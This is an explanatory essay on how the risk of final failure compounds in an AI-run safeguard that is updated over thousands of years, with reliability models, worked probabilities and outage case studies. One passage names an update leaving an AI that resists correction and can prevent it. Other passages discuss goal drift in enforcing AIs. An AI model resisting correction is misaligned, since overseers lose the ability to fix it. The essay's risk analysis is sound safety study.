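# Compounding error in an AI-run safeguard that updates itself for thousands of years

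## Why a long-lived AI safeguard must be updated, and why that is a risk

A safeguard is a system meant to prevent some catastrophe for as long as it works. In an AI-run safeguard, AI systems rather than officials watch for the danger, decide what counts as a breach and act to stop it. Nobody has built one to last for centuries, let alone millennia, but several writers on the long-term future think advanced AI would make this possible. Compounding error is an obvious worry. Over thousands of years the safeguard will need thousands of repairs and improvements, each with a small chance of breaking it for good, and those chances add up.

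Suppose, for example, that most of the world's governments agree to outlaw a weapon that could end civilisation, but none trusts the others, or its own successors, to keep the agreement. They hand enforcement to an AI institution, which inspects laboratories, tracks shipments of the necessary materials and has enough force to shut down a workshop where somebody is building the weapon. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list such a ban in *AGI and Lock-in* among the goals that an AI institution could pursue. They add that the institution would not have to judge every borderline case as its founders would have, so long as it stopped all the flagrant ones.

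Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how founders might build such an institution. They would train an AI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, give that AI authority over the police and military machines, and store copies of it in several places. Because the working AIs keep learning, the institution would reload the original AI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill argues that two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty.

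The argument for a lasting ban is that people do not reliably forget how to build a weapon, so a ban that lapses after eighty years may only have postponed the disaster. Finnveden and colleagues point to outcomes that many groups would agree must not happen even once. In *The Precipice* (2020), which Michael Aird quotes at length in *What is existential security*, Toby Ord argues more broadly that humanity has to get through its immediate dangers and then set up lasting safeguards against later ones. But the system enforcing the ban could enforce a bad rule for just as long, which is why much of the writing on the subject treats such systems as a threat.

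### The claim that AI institutions could last for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument that such an institution is feasible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument does not require superintelligence.

Finnveden and colleagues make three claims about what AGI would make possible. People could preserve a detailed specification of a goal far into the future without losing any information, because digital storage allows error correction. With enough investment, they could build institutions that pursue the goal competently and faithfully until something external stops them or the goal itself requires them to stop. And if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could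 last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims about feasibility depend on two large assumptions. The first is that people learn to give an AI the goals they intend, at least in an easier version of the problem, where the AI is no smarter than its makers and faces no competition from less careful designs. The second is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs to watch everybody else.

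Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and fending off outsiders solid, but they are less sure that the AI systems would keep their goals. They say they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because that is compatible with complete stagnation.

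In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality brings stability at all. He argues that software is already immortal in the relevant sense, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, is more sympathetic but identifies the assumption of dominance as a weak point. Technology might well remove ageing, succession and natural disasters as causes of upheaval, but competition between societies is harder to remove, and a safeguard with rivals has to keep changing to stay ahead of them.

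### Why nobody can leave it alone

Software ages in two ways, according to the computer scientist David Parnas in *Software Aging* (1994). Its owners fail to change it as needs change, or they change it and damage it in the process. Parnas calls the objection that a program, as a piece of mathematics, does not decay "true but not really relevant". His own first product, from 1960, would still have done its job perfectly in 1994 if he could have found a Bendix computer to run it on. That hardware became rare in 34 years, and ten thousand years is almost three hundred times as long.

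The weapon ban would have the same problem early on. Its processors and sensors wear out. The factory that made them closes, the nearest substitute needs different control software, and the customs records that the inspectors read arrive in a new format. Someone also discovers a way to make the weapon from other materials, and an inspection system that checks only for the old ones misses it.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AI with a mission in the real world "must undergo some changes", because it has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals are intertwined with everything else it has learned, as human goals seem to be, learning may occasionally shift them. Error correction would not prevent these shifts, because the machine would be processing its data correctly.

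An institution with enough power could forbid new technology everywhere, which Finnveden and colleagues mention as an extreme option. This would reduce the changes the safeguard needs but not eliminate them. Threats would largely stop changing, and chip designs would never have to go out of production. But parts would still wear out, so the institution would have to keep replacing them and maintaining the factories that make the replacements.

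An *update*, then, is any change to the safeguard's code, model, hardware or rules, and repairs count.

### How an update can end the protection

A *flaw* is a defect that an update or decay introduces, whether or not it ever causes harm. A *latent flaw* is one that is present but has not yet shown itself.

Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, had an outage on 5 December 2025 while protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The protection needed a larger memory buffer, which engineers introduced gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger buffer, so they switched the tool off through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds. To do this, they used an emergency switch on a type of rule to which nobody had ever applied it. A flaw in the code then made the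 software look for an object that did not exist, and requests began to fail. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the flaw had gone undetected for many years. Customers who account for about 28% of the company's traffic lost service for about 25 minutes, until the engineers reversed the change.

Checks can also miss a new flaw on the day it arrives. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows machines a routine update with instructions for detecting new threats. The update carried one more input than the software had rules for, and the machines crashed. Meyers (2024) told the US Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* that validation procedures in use for a decade had missed the mismatch because that situation had never occurred.

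Both firms were making the change to protect people. Urgency adds to the danger. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that during a run of outages in November 2026, sources at Wall Street banks and the US National Security Agency told Congress that the cause was a rush of updates to defend against AI-assisted attacks. One congressional official said organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which AI uncovers security flaws, IT teams hurry to fix them, and some of the fixes bring systems down.

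People could repair the damage from these incidents. Cloudflare needed less than half an hour, and CrowdStrike had about 99% of Windows sensors back online within ten days. In that respect, the incidents are poor analogies for a safeguard's *final failure*, in which it stops protecting and nobody can restore it. The simple models of the problem treat final failure as permanent. An outage in the weapon ban would become final if somebody built and used the weapon while inspectors couldn't detect it, or if the flaw also disabled the means of repair. It would also become final if the update left an AI that resisted correction and had the power to prevent it.

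### How small chances add up

The calculation uses three probabilities. The *flaw chance*, p, is the probability that a proposed update contains a dangerous flaw before anyone checks it. The *miss rate*, v, is the probability that verification passes a dangerously flawed update. The *failure chance per update*, q, is the probability that an update leads to final failure, given that the safeguard has survived so far. If nothing else intervenes, such as a return to the previous version, q is p times v.

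The *cumulative failure probability* is the chance that final failure has happened by a given time. If q is the same for every update, the safeguard survives one update with probability 1 − q, and n updates with probability (1 − q)^n. The cumulative failure probability is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

which for small q is very close to 1 − e^(−qn). In practice only the product of q and n matters. Making each update ten times safer and then making ten times as many of them leaves the total where it was.

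Suppose a safeguard must last 10,000 years and is updated every two years, or 5,000 times in all. If one proposed update in 1,000 contains a dangerous flaw, about five flawed updates will be proposed over that period. Without verification, q equals p, or 1 in 1,000, and the cumulative failure probability is 99.3%. If verification misses one flaw in ten, q falls to 1 in 10,000 and the cumulative probability to 39%. If it misses only one in 1,000, q is 1 in a million and the cumulative probability is about 0.5%. This last case, with p and v both at 1 in 1,000, is a convenient running example.

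The half-percent figure depends on both inputs staying the same for 10,000 years, and real checks give some reason for doubt. CrowdStrike was releasing 10 to 12 of these content updates a day, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024), a summary of the hearing. If the firm kept up that pace throughout the decade that Meyers described as free of such incidents, it sent out roughly 40,000 updates before one of them crashed its customers' machines. One accident is weak evidence for a rate, but a safeguard with a q of 1 in 40,000 would face a 12% chance of final failure over 5,000 updates, more than twenty times the figure in the running example.

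### "For ever" and "over a horizon"

Two questions about these totals are easily confused. The first is whether the risk is *bounded*, meaning that the cumulative failure probability stays below some fixed number less than 1 however long the safeguard runs. The second is whether the risk is small over a stated *horizon*, the period over which it is added up, such as 10,000 years.

If q is constant and greater than zero, the cumulative probability of failure approaches 100%, because the probability of surviving n updates, (1 − q)^n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. The running example looks safe over 10,000 years, but at the same q it has a 39% chance of failing within a million years and a 99.3% chance within ten million. The table gives the cumulative failure probability for several values of q, with one update every two years.

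| Failure chance per update (q) | 10,000 years (5,000 updates) | 1 million years (500,000 updates) | 10 million years (5 million updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Ord draws the same contrast for existential risk, the risk that humanity loses its long-term potential through extinction or some other irreversible disaster. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be about 90%. Aird adds an intermediate case in *What is existential security*. If the risk stayed at 1 in 100 trillion per year, and some physical limit, such as the death of the last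 stars, arrived after a trillion years, the total risk would be about 1%. That gives little reason for concern, even though the same constant risk would approach certainty over unlimited time.

A safeguard can also be bad even if its cumulative failure probability is bounded, for example if that probability climbs to 95% and stops there.

The central claim of *AGI and Lock-in* covers a finite period. Finnveden and colleagues expect that the end of usable resources, if not an encounter with aliens, would eventually stop even a very stable institution. Hanson likewise thinks that "forever" is beside the point when alien competitors may turn up in roughly a billion years. But even a horizon of millions of years is demanding. To get through one million years with a total risk of 1%, a safeguard that updates every two years needs a q of about 1 in 50 million, one-fiftieth of the value in the running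 example. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could begin with only enough stability for a few decades and invest in more over time. In that case, q would fall and the constant-q formula would overstate the danger.

The total risk over a given number of years also depends on how often the safeguard is updated. A safeguard updated ten times a day, the low end of CrowdStrike's rate, would receive 5,000 updates in 500 days. Over 10,000 years it would receive about 36.5 million, and holding the total risk to 0.5% would require a q of roughly 1 in 7 billion.

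## A basic model of flawed updates and decaying parts

Never updating a safeguard avoids the risk of a flawed update, but the safeguard still fails as its parts wear out and the threats change. A simple model of both dangers gives the best time to wait between updates and the most safety that any schedule can provide.

In this model, the *failure rate* is the chance per year of final failure, given survival so far. The failure rate from decay is a × t, where t is the number of years since the last update and the constant a is how fast the rate grows. Each update causes final failure with probability q. Otherwise, it renews all the parts, and the failure rate from decay returns to zero.

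### The best interval

Suppose the updates come every T years. Between two of them the failure rate from decay climbs in a straight line from 0 to aT. The area under that line is a triangle with base T and height aT, or aT²/2, and when this number is small it is very nearly the chance that decay ends the safeguard before the next update. The update itself adds q. Dividing the sum by T gives the average failure rate per year:

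q/T + aT/2

Frequent updates make the first term large, and rare updates make the second term large. Whatever T is, the two terms multiply to qa/2, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting q/T equal to aT/2 gives

best interval = √(2q/a)

lowest average rate = √(2qa)

Maintenance engineers have used the general form of this calculation for decades. *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure* (Nakagawa, 1981) describes a policy that dates back to *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies* (Barlow and Hunter, 1960). An owner replaces a machine on a fixed schedule and repairs any breakdown in between without changing the failure rate. The owner's average cost per unit of time is the price of a replacement plus the expected cost of breakdowns, all divided by the interval between replacements. Setting the price of a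 replacement to q, the price of a breakdown to 1 and the failure rate to a·t gives the formula above.

Nobody can repair a final failure, but the algebra still applies because the probability of surviving t years is about e^(−rate × t), so the interval that minimises the rate also maximises long-run survival. Nakagawa's result also implies that, at the best interval, the failure rate from decay just before an update equals the average rate over the whole cycle. As a rule of thumb, the safeguard should therefore wait to update until its failure rate from decay reaches that average.

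### The running example with decay

In the running example, q is 1 in a million and the decay constant a is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year squared. Nobody has measured a decay constant for a safeguard, and this value is convenient because it makes the two-year schedule the best one. With it, the chance of failure from decay is 1 in a million per year two years after an update, and 1 in 20,000 per year after a century without one.

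The best interval between updates is √(2 × 10⁻⁶ / 5 × 10⁻⁷), or 2 years. The lowest failure rate is √(2 × 10⁻⁶ × 5 × 10⁻⁷), or 1 in a million per year. Updates and decay each contribute half of that rate, so the cumulative failure probability over 10,000 years is about 1%, twice the figure for updates alone. Over a million years it is 63%.

Without any updates, the safeguard survives t years with probability e^(−at²/2). Its median life is √(2 ln 2 / a), about 1,665 years, and its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 70 billion. Never updating is best only for short jobs. A single update halfway through a period of H years adds q to the risk of failure and removes aH²/4, so it helps only if H is more than 2√(q/a), which is 2.8 years here.

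A median lifetime of 1,665 years without maintenance is optimistic for any machine with electronics. If the median were 30 years, a would be about 0.0015, and the best interval between updates at the same q would be 13 days. The safeguard would then have a 43% chance of failing within 10,000 years, even though each update would be as safe as before.

### Why less reliable updates should be rarer

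Now suppose that nobody verifies the updates, so that q is 1 in 1,000. The best interval between updates becomes √4,000, or about 63 years, and the lowest failure rate is about 1 in 32,000 per year. At that rate, the safeguard has a 27% chance of failing within 10,000 years, and the chance would be far higher if it kept to the two-year schedule.

| Failure chance per update (q) | Interval | Failure within 10,000 years | Failure within 1 million years |
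|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 years (best) | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 63 years | 15% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 years | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63 years (best) | 27% | almost 100% |
| any | never update | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Each update resets decay to zero but risks introducing a flaw. When that risk, q, is higher, it makes sense to tolerate more decay between updates. The best interval and the lowest achievable failure rate both grow with the square root of q, so a thousandfold increase in q multiplies both by about 32. For the same reason, verification that is a hundred times better cuts the failure rate only tenfold, and only if updates also come ten times as often, since otherwise decay becomes the main danger.

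Nuclear engineers have found cases of too much maintenance. In *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues studied tests of the valves that shut off a reactor's main steam lines. A test can reveal a broken valve, but it can also upset the plant and force a sudden shutdown. They estimated the chance of such a shutdown at 6.7% per test. Longer intervals between tests raise the risk from undetected broken valves and lower the risk from test-caused shutdowns. The two risks are equal at about 50 days, and at least one plant was testing every two weeks. Under this model, that plant's combined risk from the two was about twice what it would have been at 50 days.

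Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, call a test worthwhile if it detects more risk than it causes. That criterion rules out intervals that are too short, but it would accept a ten-year interval that leaves a broken valve in place for most of a decade. It is better to minimise the sum of the two risks, which they also define.

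The interval does not have to be exact. An interval x times the best one gives a rate (x + 1/x)/2 times the lowest, so an interval twice or half the best one raises the rate by 25%. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, use the same formula for standby equipment that is unavailable during its own tests. In one of their cases the best interval is 447 hours, but any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps the equipment's unavailability within 10% of the minimum. The equivalent range for the safeguard in the running example is about 1.3 to 3.1 years.

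Engineers who train large AI models also use the formula to decide how often to save a copy in case of a crash. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives it for a model with a trillion parameters, which its developers saved every 48 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training run on 504 processors. In two phases of that run, the interval between saves was about three times the best one, which by the formula increases the time lost by two-thirds.

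Those engineers see crashes every few days and can correct their estimates. The operators of a safeguard may never see a final failure before their own safeguard has one, and could be wrong about q by much more than a factor of three. If they believe q is 1 in a million when it is really 1 in 1,000, and so update every two years, the failure rate is about 16 times what a better schedule would have given.

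### Why the best schedule still fails in the end

The best choice of T gives the lowest failure rate that a fixed interval allows, √(2qa). This rate stays constant over time and is above zero unless q or a is zero. The probability of survival therefore tends to zero whatever the interval, as it did with updates alone.

Better updates keep the risk low for longer, but q has to be very small. With decay at the rate assumed here, keeping the risk over a million years to 1% requires a q of 1 in 10 billion and an update about once a week to keep the parts fresh. Without decay, a q of 1 in 50 million would be enough. For the risk to stay bounded for ever, the failure rate would have to keep falling, for instance because q falls over time.

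### What if an update does not renew everything?

The model's weakest assumption is that maintenance achieves full renewal. Nakagawa considers three ways maintenance can fall short, with very different consequences over 10,000 years.

An update may achieve nothing because of a wrong adjustment, a bad part or damage done during the work. If one update in ten fails this way, the effect is the same as raising *a* by 22%. The best interval drops to about 1.8 years and the 10,000-year risk rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The result is the same if every update leaves behind a tenth of the accumulated ageing, because later updates can still remove what is left.

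The result is much worse if each update takes a fixed number of years off the safeguard's age and that number is slightly too small. Suppose each two-year update undoes 1.98 years of ageing. The shortfall of 0.02 years per update accumulates, so after 10,000 years the safeguard is in effect a century old. The chance that it has failed by then is about 23%, and its median life is roughly 16,500 years.

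The same thing would happen if 1% of the decay came from something that nobody ever replaced, such as a sealed store of cryptographic keys or an old program that no one is willing to change. In this model, a single part that is never repaired eventually accounts for most of the risk, while occasional failed repairs add very little. Nakagawa's version of this case replaces the whole system after a set number of rounds, which would solve the problem if the whole system can be replaced.

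### Many small updates or a few large ones

The model also assumes that q is the same whether updates come every two years or every 63. This is hard to believe, because hardware goes out of production, and after 63 years an update might have to replace most of the safeguard at once.

If the danger of an update is proportional to the amount of change in it, and therefore to the time since the last update, then q = kT for some constant k. The average rate becomes k + aT/2, which is lowest at the shortest possible interval. If two years' worth of changes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of final failure, 63 years' worth carries about 3%, and the safeguard is almost certain to fail within 10,000 years on either schedule. The 27% in the table assumes that every update carries the same danger, regardless of its size.

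*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) finds the same dividing line in a model of AI agents whose work can be checked at intervals. If every check has some fixed cost, the square-root rule holds, even when there is also a cost proportional to the work checked. If the cost is purely proportional, the best policy is to check after every step.

Real updates probably pose each kind of danger. Switching to a new version carries some risk however little has changed, as the CrowdStrike crash showed. The size of a change alone also appears to be a poor guide to its risk. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, trained software to identify code changes that had caused incidents at Amazon's Prime Video. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.57 using only measures of size, such as lines added and deleted, and 0.81 using only measures of the code's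 structure and complexity. Adding size to the other measures made no real difference.

So splitting a large update into ten helps if the pieces are easier to understand, but may do harm if each piece needs its own risky switch-over. This evidence comes from everyday changes at one company, however, and may be a poor guide to replacing 63 years of obsolete equipment.

The number of past updates could also matter, because maintenance can cause wear. Kim and colleagues estimated that monthly tests of a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generators do more good than harm for only about five years after an overhaul, compared with about 28 years for quarterly tests. They advise caution with these figures because they had to combine wear rates from several studies.

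### Decay that does not accelerate

If decay causes failures at a constant rate h, regardless of the parts' age, new parts are no safer than old ones. The average failure rate is q/T + h, which keeps falling as T grows, so the best policy is never to update. Even then, the probability of survival tends to zero over time because the failure rate is still h.

This case is more realistic than it sounds. NASA's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance Guide* (2008) cites three studies in which only 8 to 23% of failures were related to age. A complex machine has hundreds of parts that fail for different reasons at different times, and many such machines have no clear wear-out age. Scheduled overhauls often raised the failure rate, because freshly overhauled equipment is prone to early failures. For patterns in between, whether maintenance helps can depend on timing. *Preventive Maintenance of a Two-Unit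 Priority Standby System with Repair* (2026) finds that when the failure rate rises to a peak and then falls, maintenance may help at every age beyond some threshold, or only within a limited window.

These findings are a good reason not to overhaul a working machine on a fixed schedule, but they do not justify leaving one alone for a thousand years. NASA also explains that all physical and chemical causes of failure have rates that vary with time, and that routine maintenance helps even them out into a constant average. Without maintenance, wear would show in the failure rate. Even if the hardware failed at a constant rate, the threats would still change.

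## When the total risk stays bounded

A safeguard with the same nonzero risk of failure at every update will eventually fail. It can last forever only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough that the risks of all future updates add up to a finite total. It is much harder to find something that would keep the risk falling that fast for thousands of years than to state this condition.

### The finite-sum condition

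Let q₁ be the failure chance of the first update, q₂ that of the second, and so on, with every one of them below 1. The probability of surviving the first n updates is

(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

As n grows without limit, this product stays above zero if the sum q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … is finite, and shrinks to zero if the sum is infinite.

If the risks q₁, q₂, … sum to infinity, the probability of surviving the first n updates goes to zero as n grows. This is because 1 − q is at most e^(−q) for any q, so that probability is at most e^(−(q₁ + … + qₙ)).

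If the sum of the q's is finite, then after some update the remaining q's add up to less than one half. The chance of failing during a series of updates is never more than the sum of their q's, so a safeguard that gets this far has a better than even chance of surviving everything that follows. It also has some chance of getting this far, because it only has to survive a finite number of updates, none of which is certain to end it. The chance of surviving every update is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero.

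By the same inequalities, if the q's add up to S, the cumulative failure probability lies between 1 − e^(−S) and S. These bounds are almost equal when S is small, so S is a good estimate. For Ord's steadily falling risk, S is 10%, so humanity's chance of survival is about 90%.

The formula does not require the updates to be independent, because each q is the probability of failure at that update given survival so far. Multiplying the values of 1 − q therefore gives the probability of surviving every update. If a latent flaw from update 40 makes update 41 more dangerous, q₄₁ is larger and the formula still holds. But an engineer who tests update 41 on a machine without that flaw will underestimate q₄₁.

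### Three schedules

The table compares the constant q of the running example with two schedules that start much worse, at 1 in 1,000, and then improve.

| Failure chance of the nth update | 5,000 updates (10,000 years) | 500,000 updates (1 million years) | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.50% | 39% | 100% |
| 0.001/n | 0.91% | 1.4% | 100% |
| 0.001/n² | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

In the second row the sum is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. But its partial sums grow only about as fast as the logarithm of n, so the cumulative failure probability doesn't reach 50% until about 6 × 10³⁰⁰ updates, which makes the schedule acceptable in practice. Its cumulative failure probability is, however, higher than with the constant q for roughly the first 9,800 updates, or nearly 20,000 years.

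The third schedule keeps the total risk bounded, but it requires q to fall to 1 in 25 billion by the 5,000th update. If one proposed update in 1,000 is still dangerously flawed by then, verification can miss only one such flaw in 25 million. A gentler schedule, 0.001/n^1.1, also keeps the total risk from exceeding about 1.1%, and it requires a q of only about 1 in 12 million at the 5,000th update. An approval rule could enforce a finite sum by dividing a fixed risk budget among all future updates, provided there is a way to tell which updates are safe enough to fit.

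Safer updates alone cannot keep the total risk bounded if the parts keep decaying at the same speed. With the decay constant assumed earlier, decay adds 1 in a million to the risk every two years, so the total grows without limit even if every update is flawless. Updating more often would help, but the intervals would have to shrink towards zero. If q followed 0.001/n² and the safeguard always used the best interval for the current q, the first 5,000 updates would cover only about 575 years, and the last few would come less than five days apart. To keep the risk bounded on a practical timetable, decay itself has to become less dangerous, for example because the safeguard keeps adding spare copies.

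### What would make the chances fall?

People who study self-modifying AI argued about this in 2013 on the online forum LessWrong, in response to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a draft paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. According to the post, an AI that rewrites itself should not run a significant new risk of catastrophe each time. This is why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were interested in mathematical proof, since a chain of proofs is as reliable as its axioms, however long the chain.

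In the discussion, Yudkowsky described the goal as a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure. Jonah Sinick replied that the chance of failure only needs to fall fast enough with each modification. If the chances are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is less than 2%. Another commenter asked what would make them fall. The commenter considered whether humanity or lesser AIs might solve the AI's problems for it over a long period, but found both the amount of help and the length of time implausible, and doubted that anyone could know such probabilities well enough to rely on them. Sinick answered that an AI's goals might become more stable, just as China's economy stagnated for a long time and then came much closer to steady growth.

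Sinick was right about the mathematics, but the analogy to an economy does not answer the question. In his sequence, the tenth modification has a failure chance of 1 in 100 billion, and economic history does not show how an engineer would achieve that. Economies can also recover from a bad decade. The commenter's doubt about time is weaker for a safeguard meant to last 10,000 years, because there would be centuries between early and late updates to improve its methods.

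Jacob Steinhardt suggested a different mechanism, in which every step towards failure is balanced by the chance of a step away from it. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. Benja Fallenstein illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies if its share reaches zero. If the civilisation now controls 90% and its strategy ensures that its expected share never falls, its expected share at any later date is at least 90%. Its share can't exceed 100%, so the chance that it still has something must also be at least 90%. It could lose resources in any period and still have at least a 90% chance of lasting for ever.

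This shows that the finite-sum condition can hold even if the safeguard has setbacks, so long as it tends to recover from them. The condition itself still applies, because any process that survives with positive probability has to satisfy it. Fallenstein thought the idea mostly restated the problem, since it leaves open how to find such a strategy. Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, given that testing supports them only while new situations resemble old ones. A safeguard would also need some measurable reserve of safety in place of the resources, and nobody in the discussion proposed one.

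### Is learning from experience fast enough?

Most systems become more reliable as people find and fix their flaws. Engineers describe this with reliability-growth models, which give the expected number of failures, M(t), by time t. We can apply these models to a safeguard by assuming that a small fixed share of its failures is final and using M(t) for the expected number of only those failures. In the models below, the probability of no final failure by time t is e^(−M(t)), so the total risk stays bounded below 1 only if M(t) levels off.

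*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) describes the best-known models. The oldest is a power law that Duane proposed and Crow turned into a full statistical model. The expected number of failures, M(t), grows like t raised to a power less than 1, so failures become rarer but M(t) has no limit. In the Musa–Okumoto model, M(t) grows like a logarithm, much more slowly but still without limit. In the Goel–Okumoto model, M(t) levels off.

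The table gives an invented example of each, all with a chance of final failure of about 1 in 1,000 in the first year.

| Model | Expected final failures by year t | Risk over 10,000 years | Risk over 1 million years | Risk for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duane–Crow | 0.001 × √t | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| Musa–Okumoto | 0.001 × log₂(1 + t) | 1.3% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.1 × (1 − e^(−t/100)) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

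The total risk is bounded in the Goel–Okumoto model because the model assumes a finite number of flaws and perfect repair, in which each fix removes a flaw and never adds one. Using it to argue that a safeguard's risk is bounded therefore assumes the conclusion. In this example, it still gives the higher risk of the last two models over a million years.

Miller and Peter Keiller tested whether data could decide between the models by fitting six of them to the early failures of 20 programs and predicting the later ones. Many of the predictions were useful at ordinary levels of reliability, but the results did not justify strongly recommending any model. Miller and Keiller warned that such models cannot be used to assess the extreme reliability that safety-critical systems need, or even to determine whether a program has one bug left or none.

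Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Miller and Ariela Sofer considered programs in steady use whose flaws are fixed perfectly as they appear. Such a program's failure rate falls along a smooth curve that gradually flattens, but almost any curve of that kind is possible, including both Musa–Okumoto and Goel–Okumoto. Sofer and Miller therefore calculated the highest and lowest forecasts consistent with a given failure record. Assuming only that the rate never rises and its fall never speeds up, the highest forecast keeps the rate at its present level for ever, and the lowest can take it in a straight line to zero.

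A safeguard would have even less to learn from, because it can study its near misses and minor breakdowns but can't apply lessons from a final failure.

### A limit on the harm from remaining flaws

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, derive a limit without choosing a growth curve. Suppose a program begins with N flaws, and its makers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure. A flaw that causes failures at a rate of λ per year has probability e^(−λT) of causing none in T years of use, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that is λe^(−λT).

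If λ is large, the flaw has almost certainly come to light already. If λ is tiny, the flaw rarely does any harm. The worst value is in between, at λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT). With N flaws, the expected failure rate after T years of use is therefore at most

N/(eT)

where e is about 2.718. The argument assumes that the program's use stays the same and that removing one flaw does not affect the others. If engineers need to see d failures before they can fix a flaw, the limit is d times higher.

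Knowing more about the flaws can lower the limit. *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) assumes that the logarithms of the flaws' failure rates follow a bell curve, which fits data from several operating systems. For complex software, this assumption lowers the limit by a factor of two or three, but the limit still falls only in proportion to 1/T.

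That is slow for a safeguard. If one dangerous flaw remains, guaranteeing an expected failure rate of 1 in a million per year takes about 368,000 years of use. All of that use would have to be in trials where a failure does no lasting harm. Running many simulated copies at once could shorten the wait, but only if the simulations resembled the real world closely enough to trigger the same flaws.

The guarantee is better when N is less than 1, which means that the program probably has no dangerous flaw. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the probability of survival is then at least 1 − N, however long the program runs. With N at 0.1, the program has at least a 90.5% chance of surviving for a hundred times as long as its trial period, compared with about 5% when N is 1.

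New updates undermine this guarantee because they introduce flaws that have had no trial period. To cover a safeguard's whole life, N must include every dangerous flaw that any update will introduce. In the running example, each update adds an expected p × v, or one-millionth of a flaw, so N is 0.005 after 5,000 updates, reaches 1 after a million, and keeps growing. N stays finite only if the expected number of new flaws per update, summed over all updates, is finite, which is the original condition.

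Old flaws can also become more dangerous without any update. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, explains that new faults and changes in use can make the failure rate follow a saw-tooth pattern, falling for a time and then jumping. The limit of N/(eT) does not apply just after a major change in use. In Bishop's example, a tiny program has two branches of equal length, and 99% of the test runs go down one of them. If real use is split evenly between the two, the average limit on the failure rate is 17 times higher than the tests implied. The weapon ban would face this problem whenever weapon-makers changed their methods.

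### When the updates might already be safe enough

All these calculations treat q as known, but the founders of a safeguard would be unsure of it. If they think there is a probability P that their update process will never cause final failure, then, leaving decay aside, the probability of long-run survival is at least P, however bad the process is if they are wrong.

For example, suppose P is 90% and there is a 10% chance that every update has a q of 1 in 1,000. The average q for the first update is then 1 in 10,000. If every update had a q of 1 in 10,000, the safeguard would have a 39% chance of failing within 5,000 updates. In this example, the chance is 9.9%, and it never exceeds 10%. After 5,000 safe updates, the chance that the next one is fatal has dropped to about 1 in 1.3 million. A process with a q of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly have failed by then, so the founders' successors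 can be nearly sure that they have the good process, even though no update has become safer.

Survival alone is not enough to keep the total risk bounded. Bishop and Bloomfield compare their work with a formula by Littlewood and Strigini for an assessor who starts out thinking all failure rates are equally likely. After T years without a failure, the chance of surviving t more is T/(T + t). This gives a 50% chance of lasting as long again, but the chance falls to zero as t grows. The assessor's estimate of the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/T, which is too slow for its sum over time to be finite. For survival alone to imply a bounded risk, the assessor has to start by giving some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

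Software engineers call that belief the *probability of perfection*. A program is perfect if it will never fail in a specified environment, however long it runs. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) explains why such a claim can be more useful than a very low failure rate. For an engineer to be 99% sure that a reactor's shut-down system will work on all of 100 occasions, its chance of failure must be about 1 in 10,000 each time. For 10,000 occasions, it must be about 1 in a million. But an engineer who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be 99% sure that it will work on any number of occasions.

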